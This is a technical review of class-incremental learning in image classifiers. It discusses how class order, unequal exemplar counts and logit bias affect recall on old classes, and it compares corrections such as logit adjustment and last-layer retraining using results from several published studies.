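| iCaRL | Scratch | 36.3% to 53.3% | 43.0% to 43.0% | 38.5% to 43.3% |
| EWC | Scratch | 12.5% to 39.0% | 26.2% to 27.5% | 12.5% to 28.2% |
| DER | Scratch | 16.8% to 45.5% | 24.2% to 34.2% | 26.4% to 41.3% |
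| CODA-Prompt (ImageNet-R) | Pretrained network | 18.7% to 57.8% | 39.0% to 43.9% | 21.9% to 45.5% |

Testing on three random orders can also reverse a comparison. EWC has a better worst case than DER on the three orders, but DER has the better worst case over all 90.

Three random orders understate the spread because most orders give results near the middle. The chance that three random picks all miss the hardest nine of the 90 orders is 73%. The usual calculation also makes the variance about a third too small on average. As Lai and colleagues write it, the sum of squared deviations is divided by three, but an unbiased estimate from three results would divide by two.

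With 100 classes in ten steps there are about 10⁹² possible orders, too many to test. Lai and colleagues calculate that estimating the mean accuracy to within ten points would take about 20,000 random orders. This figure is much too high, because their proof provides a guarantee that holds across all possible orders at once, which estimating a single mean does not require. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for a mean, requires 185 orders for the same precision at 95% confidence. The small experiment by Lai and colleagues also suggests that fewer orders are enough, since five or six random orders described the spread about as well as their three chosen ones.

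The EDGE protocol tests one hard, one easy and one random class order. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to turn each class name into a list of numbers, then compares the lists to measure how similar the names are. The hard order puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same step and makes consecutive steps as different as possible. The easy order spreads similar classes over different steps. The idea is that a network changes its weights more, and so forgets more, when a new step has little in common with the last one. For most methods, accuracy rose with the similarity between steps.

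The best evidence for EDGE comes from CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. L2P, another method that starts from a pretrained network, reached 58.5% accuracy with the hard order and 72.3% with the easy one. Of 600 random orders, only six gave lower accuracy than the hard order and none beat the easy one.

EDGE doesn't always find the extremes. In the table, its lowest result for DER is almost ten points above the true minimum, farther from it than the lowest of the three random orders. EDGE also depends on class names that describe what the classes look like. On photographs of skin lesions, the similarity of the names was only weakly related to the similarity of the images, with a rank correlation of 0.28. The correlation rose to 0.65 when a language model first wrote a short visual description of each class.

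The gap may also be smaller on full benchmarks. For L2P on all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, the results under EDGE ranged only from 81.7% to 84.6%. All these figures are averages over classes, so they don't show how much the recall of the weakest class changes with the order.

*TypiCore* (2026) reports averages over five random orders with 95% intervals, while *Prototype Latent World Model Replay* compares all its methods on a single shared order. That comparison is fair for the order used, but a different method could perform best on another order.

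### What an evaluation should report

- The recall of every class after the last step, with the number of test samples and a 95% interval, and the lowest recall among old and new classes separately.
- Precision and F1 for the classes that matter most, measured at the class proportions expected in use. If the report gives the area under the precision-recall curve, it should also give the share of positives.
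- Accuracy after every step, with the formulas for any averages and for the version of forgetting used.
- Separate results for a hard, an easy and at least one random class order, using the same orders for every method.

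## How unequal sample counts bias predictions toward new classes

A classifier can learn exactly what old and new classes look like and still misclassify most old images. If the training set has 20 wolves for every fox, the classifier learns that ratio along with the animals' appearance. It then predicts "wolf" in doubtful cases because that was usually right in training. This produces the low recall and high precision on foxes, the old class, shown in the fox and wolf matrix.

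### The imbalance ratio multiplies the odds

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given an image x is proportional to the product of two numbers. One is the prior, the class's share of the data. The other is the likelihood p(x | class), which measures how common images like x are within the class. Dividing the product for the new class by the product for the old class gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x)}{P(\text{old}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{new})}{p(x\mid \text{old})}\times\frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{old})}$$

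The first fraction on the right depends only on what the two classes look like. The second is the imbalance ratio ρ, because the network learns the shares from its training set. Softmax probabilities are proportional to e raised to the logit, so the natural logarithm of the odds is the difference between the two logits. For a network that fits the training probabilities exactly,

$$z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}} = \log\frac{p(x\mid \text{new})}{p(x\mid \text{old})} + \log\rho$$

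At step five of the CIFAR-100 example, ρ is 20 and log ρ is about 3.0. An image equally typical of an old class and a new class should get 50% for each, but the network gives the new class 95%. The log ρ term is the same for every image. It is 1.6 when ρ is 5 and 4.1 when ρ is 58, so it grows much more slowly than ρ.

The same factor applies to the old and new classes as groups. In the step-five training pool, new images outnumber exemplars by 5 to 1, while in the test set old images outnumber new ones by 4 to 1. The odds that an image belongs to a new class are therefore 20 times higher in the training pool than in the test set.

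### Two overlapping classes

Suppose the classifier uses only one measurement, x, per image. In both classes x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but its mean is 0 in the old class and 2 in the new class. The log-likelihood ratio of new to old is then 2x − 2. With equal counts, the best boundary is x = 1, halfway between the means, and each class has 84% recall.

At 20 to 1, the classifier predicts the new class whenever 2x − 2 + 3.0 is above zero, so the boundary moves 1.5 standard deviations, to x = −0.5. That is past the old class's mean, so the classifier labels only 31% of old samples correctly. The last two columns assume a test set with equal numbers of each class.

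| Imbalance ratio | Shift of the boundary | Old-class recall | New-class recall | Old-class precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 5 to 1 | 0.8 | 58% | 96% | 94% | 77% |
| 10 to 1 | 1.2 | 44% | 98% | 97% | 71% |
| 20 to 1 | 1.5 | 31% | 99% | 98% | 65% |
| 58 to 1 | 2.0 | 15% | 99.9% | 99% | 58% |

The shifted boundary is the best one for the training proportions. On data with 20 new samples for every old one, it classifies 96% of samples correctly, compared with 84% for the halfway boundary. The shifted boundary becomes a problem when the classifier is used on data with different proportions, such as a balanced test set.

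The loss of recall also depends on how similar the classes are. If the means are d standard deviations apart, the boundary moves by (log ρ)/d. With means four standard deviations apart, a ratio of 20 to 1 lowers old-class recall from 98% to 89%. With means only one standard deviation apart, recall falls from 69% to 0.6%. An old fox class therefore loses far more recall to a new wolf class than to a new lorry class. Wu and colleagues gave this as a reason why problems with many classes are harder, since a new class is more likely to closely resemble an old one, and the narrow margin between such classes is very sensitive to imbalance.

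### Subtracting the logarithm of the ratio

If the bias is a known factor in the odds, a developer can divide it out after training. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived the rule for any change of proportions. Multiply each output probability by the class's share in use, divide by its share in training, and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

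$$P_{\text{use}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\frac{P_{\text{use}}(y)}{P_{\text{train}}(y)}\,P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_k \frac{P_{\text{use}}(k)}{P_{\text{train}}(k)}\,P_{\text{train}}(k\mid x)}$$

One example is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of ill and healthy people. If the illness affects one person in 100 outside the study, a 90% output for "ill" from a model trained on the study's data corresponds to a probability of only about 8%.

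In incremental learning, correcting for unequal sample counts usually raises the predicted probability of the rare class. Suppose a network trained on 20 wolf images for every fox image gives a new image 80% for wolf and 20% for fox, and the two animals are equally common where the network is used. Dividing the odds for wolf by 20 lowers them from 4 to 0.2, so the corrected probability of fox is 83%.

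The correction adds log(P_use/P_train) to each class's logit. Apples are 48 times as common in the shop as in the season-five training photos, so their logit goes up by 3.9. The truffle logit goes down by 3.0 and the saffron logit by 6.0.

When all classes count equally, the developer can subtract the logarithm of each class's training share. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, write this as

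$$\text{prediction} = \arg\max_y\,\left(z_y - \tau\log\pi_y\right)$$

where π_y is the share of class y and τ is a scaling factor, equal to 1 if the network's probabilities are accurate. With the true probabilities, this rule gives the lowest possible average of the per-class error rates. In the example with two normal distributions, it moves the boundary back to x = 1. Old-class recall rises from 31% to 84%, and new-class recall falls from 99% to 84%. The correction can't separate the classes any better than their overlap allows.

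Saerens and colleagues tested their correction on an artificial data set with two classes and 20 measurements per case. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class, then tested it on mixtures with different proportions. When one class made up 10% of the test cases, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%.

They also gave a procedure for when the class shares in the new data are unknown. It starts from the training shares, corrects the outputs on unlabelled new data, and averages the corrected probabilities to re-estimate the shares, repeating until the estimates settle. In the same test, it estimated the 10% share at 14.7% and reached 93.6% accuracy, nearly as high as with the true share.

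### How training produces the bias

The derivation describes a fully trained network. The gradient of the loss shows how training gets there. For an image x with true class y, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class c is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c(x) - \mathbb{1}[c=y]$$

where p_c is the probability the network gives class c, and the last term is 1 if c is the true class and 0 otherwise. Training moves each logit against its derivative. A wolf image therefore pushes the fox logit down by an amount proportional to the probability of fox, and a fox image pushes it up by an amount proportional to the probability still missing.

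In the step-five pool, 25 images show foxes and 11,975 show something else. Suppose the network starts by assigning each of the 100 classes a probability of 1% on every image. In one pass over the pool, the fox exemplars push the fox logit up by 25 × 0.99, or about 25 units, and the other images push it down by 11,975 × 0.01, or about 120 units, for a net push of 95 units down. For wolf, with 500 images, the same calculation gives a net push of 380 units up.

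Ahn, Kwak and colleagues (2020) argue in *SS-IL* that the root cause of the bias is that the many new images keep lowering the old classes' logits. This fall has a limit because the downward push on the fox logit shrinks as the probability of fox shrinks. It cancels the upward push from the 25 fox images when the sum of p_fox over all 12,000 images equals 25. The network's average probability for fox is then 25/12,000, or 0.21%, which is the class's share of the pool. Training has built the prior into the logits, as the derivation predicts.

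*Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the expected bias toward new classes in a network that learned CIFAR-100 in ten steps of ten classes and saw each new image only once. With plain replay, the network assigned about 38% of the test images to the last ten classes, although only 10% belonged there.

Mai and colleagues also trained in a single pass, with five new classes per step and a memory of 5,000 images. After the last step, plain replay assigned 5,852 of the 9,500 old-class test images, or 62%, to the five newest classes. They report 72%, which is the share among misclassified old-class images. Plain replay assigned only 37 of the 500 new-class images to an old class.

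### Larger weights for new classes

The gradient for a class's weights in the last layer is the same number multiplied by the image's features. Many networks set negative features to zero, so the remaining features are positive. In these networks, each wolf image lowers the fox weights for every active feature, including those that foxes share, such as fur, and raises the corresponding wolf weights. Mai and colleagues found that the average weight was much higher for new classes than for old ones. The bias term, a constant that the last layer adds to each logit, was usually higher for new classes too.

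In *ScaIL*, Belouadah and Popescu (2020) measured this bias in a network that learned ImageNet in ten steps, using plain replay with 5,000 exemplars in total. Averaged over the steps, the logits of new classes were 6.45 points higher than those of old classes, which they attributed to the new classes' stronger weights. At step two, the network classified 42% of old-class test images correctly and assigned 55% to new classes. At step ten, it classified 7% correctly and assigned 88% to new classes. Recall on new classes was 83% at step two and 85% at step ten.

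Their gap is larger than the log ratio alone would produce. With 5,000 exemplars, the imbalance ratio ρ rises from about 25 to 1 at step two to about 250 to 1 at step ten, so log ρ rises from 3.2 to 5.5. A correction by log ρ would probably have been too small, though the comparison is rough because the average gap also depends on how well the images match each class.

The length, or norm, of a class's weight vector is not a reliable sign of bias. Menon and colleagues trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. Training with stochastic gradient descent with momentum gave frequent classes longer weight vectors. Training with Adam, another common procedure, gave lengths that were unrelated to class frequency or even greater for rare classes. Both procedures had similar average error rates across classes. A developer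 who trains with Adam therefore can't count on removing the bias by giving all the weight vectors the same length.

Dividing logits by a weight norm differs from subtracting a constant because division preserves each logit's sign. If the fox logit is −1 and the wolf logit is 2, dividing them by any positive numbers leaves wolf first, but subtracting 4 from the wolf logit puts fox first.

### Retraining only the last layer

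In 2019, Wu and colleagues tested whether the bias is in the last layer. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five steps of 20 classes, with 2,000 exemplars and distillation, a penalty for departing from the previous network's outputs on old classes. After the last step, the confusion matrix showed errors concentrated in the newest 20 classes. They then froze the other layers and retrained the last one on all the training images, including the old ones an incremental learner would have discarded.

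| Classes learned | Imbalance ratio in the latest step | Accuracy after incremental training | Accuracy with retrained last layer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 to 1 | 72.22% | 76.15% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 10 to 1 | 59.41% | 69.51% | 10.1 |
| 80 | 15 to 1 | 50.43% | 64.03% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 20 to 1 | 40.34% | 60.93% | 20.6 |

The gain grows with the imbalance ratio, as expected from the derivation. The frozen features could evidently support much better predictions than the last layer was making. A network trained on all the data throughout still did better, and Wu and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to the features.

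However, the retraining both balanced the classes and gave the last layer 500 images of each old class instead of 25, so some of the 20.6-point gain may come from the extra images. A correction with only two parameters, fitted without the discarded images, reached 56.69%, so most of the gain probably came from removing the bias.

Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Replay Preserve?*, used an even simpler correction to measure how much of a loss in accuracy comes from bias. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 in ten steps with 500 exemplars in total, then added the same number to the logits of the last ten classes. They chose the number so that the network's average probability for those classes matched their true share. This offset can change how new classes rank against old ones, but not the ranking within either group.

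ER-ACE, which treats new and replayed images differently in the loss, beat plain replay by 12.8 points before the offset correction and by 0.3 points after it, so nearly all of its advantage came from a smaller bias. DER++, which replays exemplars and also trains the network to reproduce the logits it gave them when they were stored, still led plain replay by 5.7 points after the correction.

Deng and colleagues then tested what different parts of DER++ contribute. The stored logits include scores for classes the network had not yet learned, and reproducing these scores keeps the logits of later classes low on old images. Removing this part lowered accuracy by 14.9 points, but the offset reduced the loss to 1.8 points. When they instead moved the stored logits of already learned classes to the wrong classes, accuracy fell by 4.3 points, and the offset reduced the loss only to 4.0. This second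 change mainly damaged the network's ability to distinguish classes from the same step. The offset cannot restore that ability because it is one constant for all the new classes.

### Where the derivation fails in deep networks

The derivation holds only if the samples of each class look the same in training and in use. Saerens and colleagues state this condition. Huang and colleagues need it to prove that the same correction is optimal when classes arrive over time, and they consider it realistic for a camera that observes wild species, whose appearance hardly changes. The condition fails if, for example, the shop repackages its old goods.

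A small memory can violate the condition even if the real images of a class don't change. The network sees the same 25 fox photos repeatedly, and their features become more alike than those of new fox photos. Wu and colleagues describe the exemplars as covering only a narrow region of the feature space. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) makes the same point about rare classes in general, whose test images remain widely spread in the feature space. A constant shift cannot widen a region that the network has learned too narrowly. Tamajo and colleagues point out that the gradient computed on a class's exemplars differs from the gradient on all its original images. This can make the network forget one old class more than another even when both have the same number of exemplars.

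Large networks can also fit every training image almost perfectly. In the example with two normal distributions, the classes overlap, so the classifier has to misclassify some samples of one class to get more of the other right, and the counts determine the best compromise. But if a network gives every training image a probability near 100% for its true class, the loss is close to zero for many different positions of the boundary. The counts then no longer determine which position the network learns, and the training procedure can affect it. Menon and colleagues point out that weighting the loss by class frequency has little effect on such networks for the same reason.

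The correction also requires accurate probabilities, and neural networks are often overconfident. If a network's logits are all twice as large as they should be, the bias term at 20 to 1 is 6.0 instead of 3.0, and subtracting 3.0 removes only half of it. The factor τ can compensate, but a developer has to choose it using images that the network has not trained on, and every exemplar set aside for this is one fewer for training.

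Finally, the counts in the latest training pool may not match the prior the network has learned. The checkout camera's network trained on 500 apple photos in season one and fewer in each later season, and it isn't obvious which count should go into the formula. Distillation makes this harder because the new network copies the outputs of an already biased one. When Ahn and colleagues showed the previous network images of new classes, it assigned most of them to the latest classes it had learned. Belouadah and Popescu found the same preference after distillation. When the network confused one old class with another, it usually chose one from the previous step. All the old classes had equal numbers of exemplars, so the log ratio between any two of them was zero and the formula would not have corrected this preference.

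*Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the sample counts with the class prior the network has learned, which it estimates by averaging the network's output probabilities. On two image collections with very unequal class sizes, this adjustment raised the accuracy of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points in each of twelve comparisons, even though many of those methods already corrected for imbalance.

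## What unequal counts do not explain

The usual account of low recall on old classes has three steps:

1. A small memory leaves each old class with few training samples, which makes the old classes a minority.
2. Training on unequal counts biases the last layer toward the new classes.
3. Correcting the network's scores for this bias therefore restores recall on the old classes.

Recent experiments at least partly contradict three predictions that would hold if unequal counts were the only cause of low recall. The first is that a network trained on every class equally often would need no correction. The second is that adding a constant to the logits would recover whatever an imbalanced network had lost. The third is that old classes with equal numbers of exemplars would lose similar amounts of recall, apart from differences in how closely they resemble the new classes.

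### Forgetting in the features and in the last layer

A network can fail on an old class either because its features no longer distinguish that class from others, so that no last layer could separate them, or because the features still distinguish it but the last layer puts the boundary in the wrong place.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) measured shallow and deep forgetting separately in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*. Shallow forgetting is the drop in the network's own accuracy on a step's classes after later steps. To measure deep forgetting, they froze the network, fitted a new linear classifier to its features for all the training images, including the discarded ones, and measured the drop in this classifier's accuracy on the old classes. For example, if the network's accuracy on some old classes falls from 80% to 30% while the new classifier's falls from 82% to 75%, shallow forgetting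 is 50 points and deep forgetting is seven.

The experiments used ten training steps on CIFAR-100, the CUB bird photographs and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. The memory held anywhere from none to all of the old data. Small memories prevented most of the deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting shrank much more slowly as the memory grew. The gap closed only when the memory held nearly all the old data. The gap also appeared with iCaRL and with Dark Experience Replay, the method that DER++ extends.

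Small memories don't always protect the features this well. In a CIFAR-100 variant with four steps of 25 classes, Lanzillotta and colleagues reduced the features to ten numbers before the last layer. With 25 exemplars per class, shallow forgetting was 52.3 points and deep forgetting was 26.2. The gap between the two was much smaller when the network was told at test time which step each image came from, with 18.5 points of shallow forgetting and 14.9 of deep forgetting.

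Lanzillotta and colleagues drew an equal share of each training batch from every step, so in their ten-step experiments the network trained on each old class as often as on each new one. The imbalance ratio by training frequency was therefore 1 to 1, and the log-ratio correction would subtract nothing. The outputs still lost far more accuracy than the features did, which unequal training frequency does not explain.

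Balancing the batches makes an old class as frequent in training as a new one, but it adds no new images. If the memory holds 25 fox photos and the new wolf class has 500, the network trains on each fox photo 20 times as often as each wolf photo, and the fox class is still short of distinct images.

The new linear classifier's training data included the discarded images, so its accuracy shows what the features could support. A developer who has only the stored samples cannot expect to reach that accuracy.

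### Why few exemplars leave the boundary undetermined

When a network trains until it fits its training images almost perfectly, its features tend to form a pattern called neural collapse. The features of each class's training images shrink toward the class average, the averages spread out as evenly as possible, and each class's weight vector in the last layer lines up with that class's average. Lanzillotta and colleagues found this pattern in incremental training too, and the features shrank more when the memory was smaller.

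The exemplars of an old class end up almost at a single point in feature space, while test images of the same class still vary. Even without this collapse, 25 exemplars can vary in at most 24 independent directions, and ResNet-18, the image network used in several of these experiments, has 512 features.

Suppose the last layer uses two features and predicts fox when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, and wolf otherwise. Every stored fox has the features (1, 0) and every training wolf has (−1, 0). Because the second feature is always zero in training, the weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) give identical scores on all the training images, which therefore provide no reason to prefer either set of weights.

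Suppose the second feature varies among test images of both classes, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier gets every test image right with weights (1, 0), but only 63% of the images in each class with weights (1, 3). Adding 1 to the fox score raises fox recall to 75% and lowers wolf recall to 50%. No constant brings both above 63%, because the boundary has the wrong slope and adding a constant shifts the boundary without changing its slope.

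Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update, pushes the model towards the better solution here, but slowly. At the settings Lanzillotta and colleagues used for CIFAR-100, it shrinks an otherwise unused weight by 0.001% per update, or about 14% over the roughly 15,600 updates in a training step. Most of what earlier training left in that weight therefore remains.

One experiment on Tiny ImageNet tested how stored exemplars misrepresent their classes, using simple classifiers built from the average features of each class and the variation of features around those averages. Accuracy dropped sharply when the classifier ignored the variation and treated all directions alike. It dropped further when the classifier also used the exemplars' averages instead of the true ones, because training had pushed the exemplars' averages too far from the centre. A classifier that took both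 statistics from the exemplars did worse than the network's last layer. Refitting the last layer on the exemplars may therefore repeat the original error.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation. The weights for new classes start much smaller than the trained weights for old classes, and this mismatch makes the class averages grow from step to step. Starting the new weights at a matching size stopped the growth but had a negligible effect on forgetting and accuracy.

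Their theory supports the finding that a small memory helps the features, but its guarantee is weak. It measures how separable two classes are by the squared distance between their averages, divided by the total variance within them:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)}$$

Without a memory, the averages of old classes soon lose their component in the directions that separate the current classes, and the network treats old images much like images of classes it never learned. With a memory, the theory assumes that the features of an old class are a mixture, in which a share π behaves like the features of a class in training and the rest like those of an unknown class. The separability then stays on the order of π²/(1 − π)² however long training continues. This ratio is 1 when π is one half, but about 0.01 when π is one tenth. Any memory therefore keeps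 the separability above zero, but that doesn't make the classes easy to tell apart.

### Minority collapse

Unequal counts can also damage a network in a way that the log-ratio correction does not cover. Lanzillotta and colleagues describe minority collapse, an effect from earlier theoretical work. When a class's share of the training data falls below a critical threshold, its features shrink toward zero, and the weight vectors of such classes converge to the same constant vector.

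If fox and bear are both old classes with the same weight vector, every image gets the same logit for both, apart from the constants in the last layer. Adding a number to one class's logit makes that class score higher than the other on every image, so the network cannot tell foxes from bears. The log-ratio derivation assumes a network that fits the training probabilities exactly, which this network cannot do.

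The damage happens during training, and a developer can prevent it there. In the experiments with balanced batches, the old classes kept their evenly spread pattern. Balanced batches therefore protect against minority collapse, but the boundary remains undetermined because there are too few distinct images.

### Networks that start with pretrained features

Many newer methods start from a network pretrained on a large image collection. Lanzillotta and colleagues tested two networks pretrained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset CUB. Deep forgetting was negligible, even with very small memories, but the gap between the two kinds of forgetting remained, so nearly all of the loss occurred in the last layer.

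This simplifies a developer's choice in one respect, because protecting the features gains little, but it does not make a constant correction sufficient. On CUB, neural collapse appeared much sooner in a pretrained network than in one trained from scratch, so the exemplars also lost their variation sooner.

### How much a single offset recovers

Deng and colleagues tested how much a constant correction can improve accuracy by adding the same number to the logits of the ten newest CIFAR-100 classes. The table gives accuracy after ten steps with 500 exemplars in total, averaged over 32 runs.

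| Method | Accuracy as trained | Accuracy after the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 21.8% | 36.0% |
| ER-ACE | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| DER++ | 37.0% | 41.7% |

The offset adds 14 points to plain replay, so a large part of the loss comes from a bias toward the newest classes. It adds less than two points to ER-ACE, so a developer could get nearly all of ER-ACE's benefit in this experiment by applying the offset, a single number, to plain replay after training.

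But 36% is still well below the 66.8% that Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues reached on CIFAR-100 in ten steps when they kept all the old data. Their set-up differed, so the comparison is rough, but the remaining gap is larger than the gain from the offset.

If a fox image gets a higher logit for bear than for fox, and both are old classes, the offset can't make the network predict fox. Deng and colleagues used this limit to sort the losses from two changes to DER++ into those a constant can repair and those it can't.

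The first change stops the network from matching stored scores for classes it learned later. The second moves the stored scores for already learned classes to the wrong classes.

The table shows how many points each change lowers accuracy. A negative number means the changed network was more accurate than normal DER++. In the last column, the network only had to choose among the ten classes of the correct step.

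| Change to DER++ | As trained | One offset for the newest classes | A separate offset for each step | Step given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop matching scores of later classes | 14.9 | 1.8 | −2.4 | −5.0 |
| Swap scores among known classes | 4.3 | 4.0 | About 4 | 12.4 |

The exact stored scores of later classes hardly matter. When Deng and colleagues replaced them all with the constant −2, accuracy stayed within one point of normal DER++. In another set of 20 runs, matching these scores raised accuracy on the older classes by 17.8 points and lowered it on the newest ones by 8.9, as expected from shifting a biased boundary.

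Swapping the known scores removes information about which classes resemble the one in the stored image, but keeps the counts and the probability that the stored scores give to each step the same. Swapping also lowered performance on two other networks, by 4.2 and 3.2 points after the offset. Not matching later classes had lowered performance on the original network, but raised it on these two by 1.6 and 0.6 points.

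Setting the offset also requires knowing how common the newest classes will be in use. Deng and colleagues needed only 500 withheld training images to fit it, five per class. When they kept that offset but raised the share of the ten newest classes from 10% of the test images to 30% or 50%, it lowered the accuracy of every network, by about two points at 30% and by six to eight points at 50%.

### Equal storage, unequal forgetting

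An offset for the newest classes treats all old classes alike, and so does a correction based on counts if every old class has the same number of exemplars. Tamajo and colleagues measured how much performance differs among old classes with equal counts.

The sample covered 1,200 training steps, half from CIFAR-100 and half from Tiny ImageNet. The runs varied the order of the classes, the share of classes added per step (10%, 20% or 50%) and the share of each old class's images kept in memory (8%, 20% or 40%). On CIFAR-100, those memory shares equal 40, 100 or 200 exemplars per class, more than the usual 20. Within a run, every old class had the same number of exemplars.

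Half of the training loss came from the exemplars and half from the new images. Step two had as many old classes as new ones, so the network trained on each old class about as often as on each new class. At step three, each new class appeared only about twice as often as each old one. The log-ratio formula therefore gives a frequency bias that is zero or small.

Two measures describe how unequal forgetting was across classes. Both use a per-class score in which 0 means no forgetting and 1 means complete forgetting. The forgetting range is the score of the most forgotten class minus that of the least forgotten. The half-gap ranks the classes by forgetting, splits them into two halves and subtracts the average score of the less forgotten half from that of the more forgotten half.

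Suppose four old classes each had 80% recall when they were new and now have 72%, 64%, 40% and 24%. Their forgetting scores, the fractions of the original recall they lost, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The range is 0.6. The half-gap, the mean of the two highest scores minus the mean of the two lowest, is 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45.

The table gives the average results for runs that added 10% or 20% of the classes at a time.

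| Data | Training step | Forgetting range | Half-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3 | 0.71 | 0.27 |

The average half-gap ranged from 0.25 to 0.28, including the runs that added half of the classes at once. In 12% of the sampled steps, the least forgotten class had improved slightly since its introduction.

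Some of this spread is due to chance. If 20 old classes all truly fell from 80% recall to 50%, testing each on 100 images would still produce a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.25 and a half-gap of about 0.1. The measured averages on CIFAR-100 are more than twice as large, so most of the difference between classes is probably real. The half-gap is the safer measure because the range depends on only two classes and grows with the number of classes even when nothing else changes.

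### Three measures of interference

To explain the differences, Tamajo and colleagues compared each training update with the update that would have helped a given old class most. For class c, let g_c be the gradient of the loss on all the original training images of that class. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a gradient that points the same way as g_c lowers the loss on class c, and one that points the opposite way raises it. They defined the interference of any gradient component v with class c as

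$$I_c(v) = -\frac{\langle v, g_c\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

The interference of v is positive when v hinders learning of the class. Suppose that the gradient from the original images, g_c, is (3, 4) and the gradient from the exemplars alone is (1, 1). Along the direction of g_c, the original images would contribute 5 units of progress and the exemplars 1.4. Subtracting g_c from the exemplar gradient gives (−2, −3), whose interference is 3.6, the difference between 5 and 1.4.

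Three sources of interference can differ between old classes, and Tamajo and colleagues added up each one over the whole training step:

- Self-interference is the missing progress in the example, caused by the difference between a class's exemplars and its original images.
- Cross-class interference comes from the same kind of difference in all the other old classes.
- New-class interference comes from the new images, through the last-layer weights that compute the old class's logit.

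Each measure is weighted by its source's share of the training loss. Gradients for a whole network require a lot of computation, so only those of the last layer were used, at the start of the step and after each pass through the data.

They then tested how well each measure ranked the old classes by forgetting at the end of the step. The table gives the average rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relationship.

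| Measure | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interference | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| New-class interference | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| Cross-class interference | 0.19 to 0.20 | 0.36 to 0.40 |
| All three in one linear model | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.72 to 0.77 |

Self-interference is the best single predictor of low recall. Recall suffers most in classes whose exemplars poorly represent the discarded images. How well exemplars represent those images can vary widely between classes with the same number of exemplars. For example, 25 photos may be enough to represent oranges but not dogs.

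New-class interference mostly overlaps with self-interference. The correlation between new-class interference and forgetting on CIFAR-100 drops to between 0.22 and 0.30 once the other two measures are held constant. Tamajo and colleagues suspected that new classes cause self-interference by pushing the network into a state where the exemplars represent their class badly. To test this, they repeated some training steps with the same exemplars and starting weights but different new classes. An old class tended to have higher self-interference in the runs where the new classes interfered with it more (average correlations of 0.40 to 0.76).

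These results are correlations, and they come only from plain replay in the second and third steps. Developers can't use the measures as a warning in practice, because all three require the gradient on the original images of each old class. The measures are more useful for explaining why equal storage does not produce equal recall.

### Similarity between old and new classes

An earlier paper, *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2024), reported that classes with similar accuracy when first learned had very different accuracy later. It attributed the differences to resemblance between old and new classes. For example, a network that knows "male" and "dog" and then learns "female" is more likely to forget "male", because "female" needs similar features.

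In one study, networks learned 50 CIFAR-100 classes, then the other 50 in steps of ten, five or two, with 20 exemplars per class. Similarity between an old class and a new one was measured as the average logit for the old class when the network trained on the first 50 classes was given images of the new one. Across plain replay and three other methods, an old class's similarity to the later classes had a correlation of about 0.6 with its forgetting.

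This explanation is compatible with the effect of unequal counts. In the example with two normal distributions, an imbalance of 20 to 1 lowered an old class's recall far more when the new class lay close to it. Xu and colleagues attribute the conflict between similar classes to the imbalance between exemplars and new images. Similarity would then determine which old classes lose recall because of the imbalance.

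The similarity measure predicts forgetting less well over a wider set of conditions. Tamajo and colleagues point out that the original analysis used only one class order and one memory size. In their own runs, the measure correlated moderately with forgetting at step two, but at step three on Tiny ImageNet its average rank correlation was only 0.25, compared with 0.56 for self-interference.

The comparison somewhat favours the interference measures, since they use information from the training step itself and from discarded images. A developer can compute similarity before the step begins, using only the current network and the new images. Xu and colleagues did this to find the old classes most similar to each new class, then added a penalty that pushed the new class's features away from theirs. Adding the penalty to existing replay methods raised accuracy by a modest 2.56 points at most,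 and it is unclear how much of that gain went to the most forgotten classes.

### When the network learned the class

When a class arrived can also matter, even if counts are equal. Ma and Zhu's running score gives recent samples more weight. They proved that if two classes have the same total number of training samples, and one has had at least as many samples so far as the other at every point in training, that class cannot finish with the higher score. If the influence of samples strictly fades and that class was ahead at any point, it finishes with the lower score.

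The proof uses the fact that later samples have more weight. Both classes have the same number of samples, and each sample of the earlier class can be paired with one of the later class that arrives at the same time or afterwards. The later class therefore has at least as much total weight.

The theorem does not cover classes that overtake each other. If the samples arrive in the order A, B, B, A, with weights 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, class A finishes at about +0.19 and class B at about −0.19, although A came first.

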